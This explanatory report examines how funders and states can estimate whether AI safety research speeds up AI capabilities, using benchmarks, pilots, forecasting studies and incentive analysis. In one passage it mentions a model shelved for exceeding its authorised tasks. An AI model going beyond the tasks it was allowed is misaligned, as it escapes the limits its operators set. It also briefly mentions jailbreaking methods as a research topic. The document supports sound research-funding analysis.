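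Delay does harm too. An AI system that could help develop vaccines won't help in the next pandemic if it arrives too late. Poor products are also a crude way to slow AI down, because they hold back harmless uses along with dangerous ones, and the delay ends as soon as somebody fixes the fault.

Companies also have a strong incentive to fix faults that cost them sales, so outside researchers who find such a fix first may bring it forward by only a few months. Companies have less reason to pay now for research that matters only for much more powerful systems, so outsiders who do it are less likely to duplicate work that would have happened anyway.

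Any acceleration in capabilities from compute bought with the extra revenue should count as spillover, however useful the product is. The extra sales should not count by themselves, because selling the same model to a million more people doesn't make it more capable. A funder should account separately for harm from wider use of an imperfect model, subtracting it from the safety benefit. For the invoice agent, the funder would record a loss of $1.25 per invoice under safety and separately estimate how many days sooner its profits lead to more capable models.

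## Which measures can be estimated before the research is done

Funders usually have to estimate spillover before the research begins, when they have no new model to test and no sales to count. Economists call this an ex ante estimate, and they call an estimate that uses the results ex post. The measures differ in how much of the necessary data is available before the research begins.

| Measure | Data it needs | When the data exist | What a funder can learn beforehand |
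|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities correlation | Many models' scores on a safety benchmark and on capability benchmarks | Now, if the benchmark exists | How the benchmark behaves, but not what the project will do |
| Before-and-after test | Models built with and without the method | After a pilot | A rough gain at small scale |
| Deployability | Reasons customers or regulators reject current models, then sales | The reasons now, the sales long after release | Whether the project removes a known obstacle |
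| Months of acceleration | Chance of success, size of the gain, independent-discovery lag | Chance and size after the project, the lag perhaps never | A range of days based on forecasts |
| Gain for a rival | All of these, plus what the rival knows and can absorb | Much of it stays secret | Usually no more than a judgement |

A benchmark's correlation with capability can be calculated before the research is done, but it is the same for every project that aims at the benchmark. A project to filter the model's outputs gets the same figure as one to train the model on far more data, although only the second is likely to make the model more capable.

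A before-and-after test measures a project's own effect on capabilities, but it requires a working version of the method. A funder can pay for a small pilot, run the test on it, and then decide whether to fund the rest. This doesn't help with theory or interpretability research, which may never produce a method to test.

Deployability is partly predictable because companies and customers often know what is holding a product back. After OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for exceeding its authorised tasks, a method for keeping agents within their limits would clearly be worth money. How much money is much harder to predict, as OpenAI's staff found with ChatGPT.

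Acceleration requires the most forecasting, since a funder has to predict whether the research will succeed, how large the gain will be and how soon someone else would have found the same result. Once the research is done, its results show whether it succeeded and give a good idea of how large the gain was. How soon someone else would have found the same result remains a guess, which is one reason Christiano and Habryka still disagreed about RLHF years after the work was done.

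### Questionnaires, exclusions and ratings

Hendrycks and Mazeika designed the X-Risk Sheet, a questionnaire that researchers fill in about their own safety papers. In the part on the balance between safety and capability, researchers explain how their work improves safety more than general capabilities, and how it might speed up capabilities. They also say whether the work advances tasks that ordinary capabilities research already covers, and whether general cognitive ability predicts how well people do at the task studied.

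Researchers can answer these questions before they start because the answers don't require data. Having to name a route from the project to capability may also make them notice one they had overlooked. But the answers are in words, so a funder can't add them up or easily compare two projects. Researchers can also describe what their method does to their own model better than they can predict what other people will do with the idea. The researchers who studied induction heads could have written that their work might inspire a new architecture, but they could hardly have predicted Mamba.

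The US National Science Foundation excluded proposals from its programme on safe learning-enabled systems if they would increase safety mainly by improving standard performance measures unrelated to safety, such as accuracy on ordinary tasks. The programme gave $10.9 million to 11 projects in its first year, according to the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP robotics laboratory, whose members won two of the grants.

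A reviewer can apply this rule to a written proposal in minutes, and it should catch the most obvious cases of capability research presented as safety research. However, it covers only how a project makes systems safer, not the project's other effects. A method that makes a model more aware of its own situation could pass, and so could an interpretability tool that turns out to help capability researchers more than safety researchers. The NSF's call for proposals, now archived, invited work on inspecting models' internal logic and on "improving the performance by directly adapting the systems' internal logic". Some of that work could easily have spillover without breaking the rule.

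Bucknall and colleagues rate four areas of safety research to help states decide what to research with a rival. The table shows their ratings for the two risks that concern capability.

| Area | Advances the frontier | Helps the rival catch up |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |

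Verification means checking claims about an AI system, such as how much compute a developer used to train it. This mostly confirms what the developer already knows. Protocols are written versions of existing good practice, so they needn't contain anything new. Computing clusters and research software, however, have many uses besides safety. Evaluations can require techniques for getting a model to perform as well as possible. One such technique, telling language models to "think step by step", greatly improved their results on many tasks, and some reasoning models now have this instruction built in.

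These ratings are judgements. Bucknall and colleagues explain each one but don't define "minimal" or "moderate" in days or index points. The risk also varies within an area. They think formal verification, which tries to prove that a system has some property, could reveal properties its developers didn't know about, whereas certifying the compute used in a training run probably has no effect on capability. Their four areas don't include methods that change how a model behaves, such as RLHF, although those methods have caused most of the argument about spillover.

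States have made this kind of judgement before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Bucknall and colleagues say this was possible partly because the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. A state can apply the same test to a safety method by asking how much of the surrounding system it would have to explain to share the method.

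### How well people and models predict research results

All these tools depend on how well someone can predict what research will do. Ren and colleagues conclude that intuitive arguments are a poor guide to whether a safety benchmark correlates with capability. For most of the safety areas they studied, they wrote down common arguments for and against working on the area, then measured how its benchmarks correlated with capability. One argument was that bias will largely go away without dedicated work, because more capable models understand racism better and developers can tell them to avoid it. But scores on the main bias benchmarks did not improve consistently with capability.

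This shows that people can argue plausibly for the wrong answer, but not how often experts would choose it. Nobody had assigned probabilities to the arguments before seeing the results, so it was not a proper test of forecasting.

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested how well experts could predict research results. Groups of five researchers saw pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two jailbreaking methods, and judged which had done better on most of the benchmarks in the original paper. They judged 45 pairs on topics they knew, including alignment. Their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Even the best researcher on each topic, chosen after the answers were known, averaged 60%.

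With so few pairs, the experts' true accuracy could be between about 35% and 63%. Wen and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier comparisons and gave it a tool for finding papers. It got 64.4% of the same pairs right. On the full test set of 1,585 pairs it got 77% right, compared with about 51% for GPT-4.1 without the training. The 51% understates the untrained model's ability, because an answer counted as wrong if it changed when the two ideas swapped places. Under this rule, a model that guessed at random each time would score only 25%.

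A spillover estimate requires predicting the size of the difference between two ideas, not just which is better. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, tested this kind of prediction on 269 edits to machine learning programs. For each edit, five language models saw the code, its current score and the proposed edit, and predicted the new score. To compare different tasks, the team divided each change in score by the standard deviation of the score changes on that task.

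| Model | Variation explained (R²) | Slope | Direction right | Average actual change when the model predicted 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 82% | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 78% | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 76% | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 72% | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 69% | 0.62 |

The slope is how much the predicted change rises for each unit of actual change. Since every slope is below 1, all five models underestimated the changes that turned out to be large. Opus 5.5 predicted, on average, about 1.2 standard deviations for changes that were actually 2.

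Enlarging every forecast to correct this would be a mistake. A sensible forecaster with incomplete information makes cautious predictions, and so underestimates the cases that turn out to be extreme. The last column, R² divided by the slope, gives the average actual change per unit of predicted change. For Opus 5.5 this was 0.8, so its forecasts of large changes were already slightly too large. The main difficulty is predicting which ideas will have a large effect.

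Accuracy also varied a lot by task. Opus 5.5's predictions explained 94% of the variation on one task and 39% on another, and GPT-6 Astra's ranged from 81% to 2%. The models may do worse on real grant proposals, because these cover a narrower range of ideas. Bansal and colleagues had asked for half of the changes to lower the score, which grant applicants would not set out to do.

Some of the error is unavoidable, since the same experiment can give different results when repeated. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, given the results of earlier experiments in the same series. Using the last score as the prediction gave an average error of 0.61 on their scale, and using the best score so far gave 0.56. Jaffe and Sherburn also ran 24 experiments nine times each, and estimated from the results that even a perfect forecaster would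 have an error of at least 0.21. Models have closed about half of the gap between 0.61 and 0.21. If the trend continues, they will close 90% of it by about October 2030.

So forecasts can do better than chance or a simple rule, but all these studies tested forecasts of the score that the researchers were trying to change. Spillover, the effect on other scores, is probably harder to predict because the people who propose a safety method have thought less about how it affects performance in mathematics or programming.

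### From a forecast to a number of days

A hypothetical project shows how uncertain the result can be. A team wants to train AI agents to check their plans before acting, which might also make the agents better at ordinary work. The team thinks there is a 40% chance of some gain in general capability and splits that 40% among three possible sizes of gain. Effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and the funder cares about a threshold 12 months after publication.

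The team is also unsure about the independent-discovery lag and considers averages of 3, 6 and 24 months equally likely. The chance that nobody else has found the method after 12 months is then 2%, 14% or 61%, which averages 25%. The last column is this 25% multiplied by the chance of each gain and by the days it saves.

| Compute-equivalent gain | Chance | Days saved at first | Contribution to the expected days at month 12 |
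|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| 1.05 | 30% | 7 | 0.5 |
| 1.3 | 9% | 35 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1% | 148 | 0.4 |

The expected acceleration is 1.7 days. But there is a 90% chance that the project makes no difference by month 12, because either it adds no capability or someone else has found the same method. The central 98% interval runs from 0 to 35 days.

The average depends mostly on unlikely cases. The two largest gains together have a 10% chance but contribute 70% of the expected days. The 24-month lag has a one-in-three chance and contributes 80%. If the chance of a threefold gain were 3% instead of 1%, the average would rise from 1.7 days to 2.4, and few people could say with confidence which probability is right.

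A funder that looks only at the most likely outcome would therefore record zero spillover for every such project. If it funded 100 of them, and their outcomes were independent, there would be a 22% chance that at least one sped up AI by 148 days.

### What a pilot can narrow

Suppose the funder first pays for a small before-and-after test. The test detects a gain 95% of the time if the true gain is 3, 80% if it is 1.3, and 20% if it is 1.05. When there is no gain, it gives a false alarm 5% of the time. Updating the team's probabilities with the result gives these estimates.

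| Stage | Chance of this result | Expected days | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the pilot | – | 1.7 | 0 to 35 |
| The pilot finds no gain | 83% | 0.7 | 0 to 7 |
| The pilot finds a gain | 17% | 6.4 | 0 to 148 |

Usually the pilot finds no gain, and the interval shrinks to a fifth of its former width. If it finds a gain, the interval widens, because a very large gain has become more plausible. The funder then knows which project needs a bigger test. If that test established a gain of 1.3, the expected acceleration would be 9 days, and all the remaining uncertainty would be about the lag, which no experiment on the method can determine. The estimate would be less than a day if the lag averaged 3 months, and 21 days if it averaged 24 months.

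There is some evidence that early results improve forecasts. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, asked Claude Opus 5 to predict the effects of untested changes to how developers train or run a model. In five research settings, giving it records of earlier experiments in the same setting raised the average rank correlation between predicted and actual gains from 0.51 to 0.77.

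Most of these settings had hundreds of records, far more than a pilot would produce. The setting closest to a pilot had 34, from experiments that used reinforcement learning to teach a model programming. Using those 34 records raised the rank correlation from 0.48 to 0.62 and cut the average error from 6.0 percentage points to 4.2. This is useful, but an error of that size could still hide most of the spillovers a funder would want to know about.

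Records from other settings helped less with predicting size. They raised the average rank correlation from 0.63 to 0.73 but reduced the average error by only about 7%. They can also mislead. A simple statistical method predicted that changing one model's optimiser, the procedure that adjusts its parameters, would help because similar changes had helped elsewhere. That model already used an optimiser of the improved kind, and the change made the model worse. A funder who assumes that a new safety method will have the same spillover as an older one could make the same mistake.

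A pilot also has to measure how much results vary between identical runs. In *TasteVal*, the strongest human researchers did this in their first experiment and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment in this way. Even a careful pilot measures the gain only at small scale, and the gain may change in frontier models.

### Scoring past forecasts

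A funder can find out whether its forecasts are biased by writing them down and checking them later. Suppose reviewers give each of 40 projects a 5% chance of a compute-equivalent gain above 1.3, so they expect about two such projects. If six turn up, the reviewers probably underestimated spillover, because the chance of getting at least six by luck is a little over 1%.

Forecasts of rarer events take much longer to check. If each project has a 1% chance of producing a threefold gain, 100 projects will produce no such gain 37% of the time. If the chance is 3%, this will still happen 5% of the time. One funder may never have enough completed projects to tell a 1% chance from a 3% chance, so several funders would have to pool their records.

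The scoring rule also affects which predictions reviewers have reason to give. In the invented project, the most likely outcome is zero days. A reviewer scored on average absolute error would do best by always answering zero, and would look accurate until a large spillover occurred. Under squared error, the best answer is the average, 1.7 days. Wang and colleagues asked for median predictions, and Jaffe and Sherburn limited how much any one error could count. Both choices are reasonable for studying typical experiments, but they provide little information about the rare cases that account for most of the average spillover.

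Reviewers can forecast observable results, such as whether the method raises a programming score, by how much, and whether two other companies adopt it within a year. Unlike a forecast of days, these forecasts can be scored directly.

Labs and funders can sometimes observe the independent-discovery lag. A lab that keeps a result private can record the date and wait for someone else to publish the same result. A funder can do the same for projects it rejects that nobody else starts for a while. Both need to list every case in advance to avoid selective memory. Private results and rejected projects may not be typical, but they would be better evidence than the six-month guess discussed earlier.

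### Who benefits from a low estimate

The person who knows most about a project is usually the one applying for funding. Ren and colleagues list grant applications among the causes of safetywashing, and a funder that penalises spillover gives applicants another reason to report a low figure. In the invented project, an applicant who believed that a threefold gain had a 3% chance could write 1% instead. The estimate would then fall from 2.4 days to 1.7, below a two-day limit, and no reviewer could prove that the 1% was wrong.

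The same team may want to look more useful to an employer or an investor. A funder can compare what the team tells them with what it says in its grant application. If a company tells customers that a method makes its agents much better at their jobs, its prediction of no spillover is hard to believe.

States have similar incentives. A state that wants access to a rival's safety research will argue that sharing it is harmless, and may understate how much it could absorb. The state that has the research may exaggerate the danger to protect its lead, or play it down if it wants an agreement for other reasons. This can happen even with protocols, which Bucknall and colleagues rate as the safest area. They note that states and companies have often used international standard-setting to advance their own interests, though they regard Chinese misuse of the process as more the exception than the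 rule.

Outside forecasters have less to gain from a low estimate, and language models could provide a cheap second opinion. Bansal and colleagues found no sign that models rated their own ideas more optimistically than others'. But the models had nothing at stake, and an applicant would still write the description that the forecaster reads. Wen and colleagues added the names of famous labs to the losing ideas to test whether appearances could mislead their system, and found little effect. The human experts were often misled by ideas that used complicated mathematics and didn't work.

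A better check is to have a separate group run the pilot. Bansal and colleagues had two different models carry out each of 66 ideas, and the results were nearly the same for 58 of them. The exceptions included ideas that left important choices open, so an applicant would have to specify the method precisely. Rival states can't easily use this check, because each would have to reveal its method to the other. They would need a third party that both trusted to run the test in secret.
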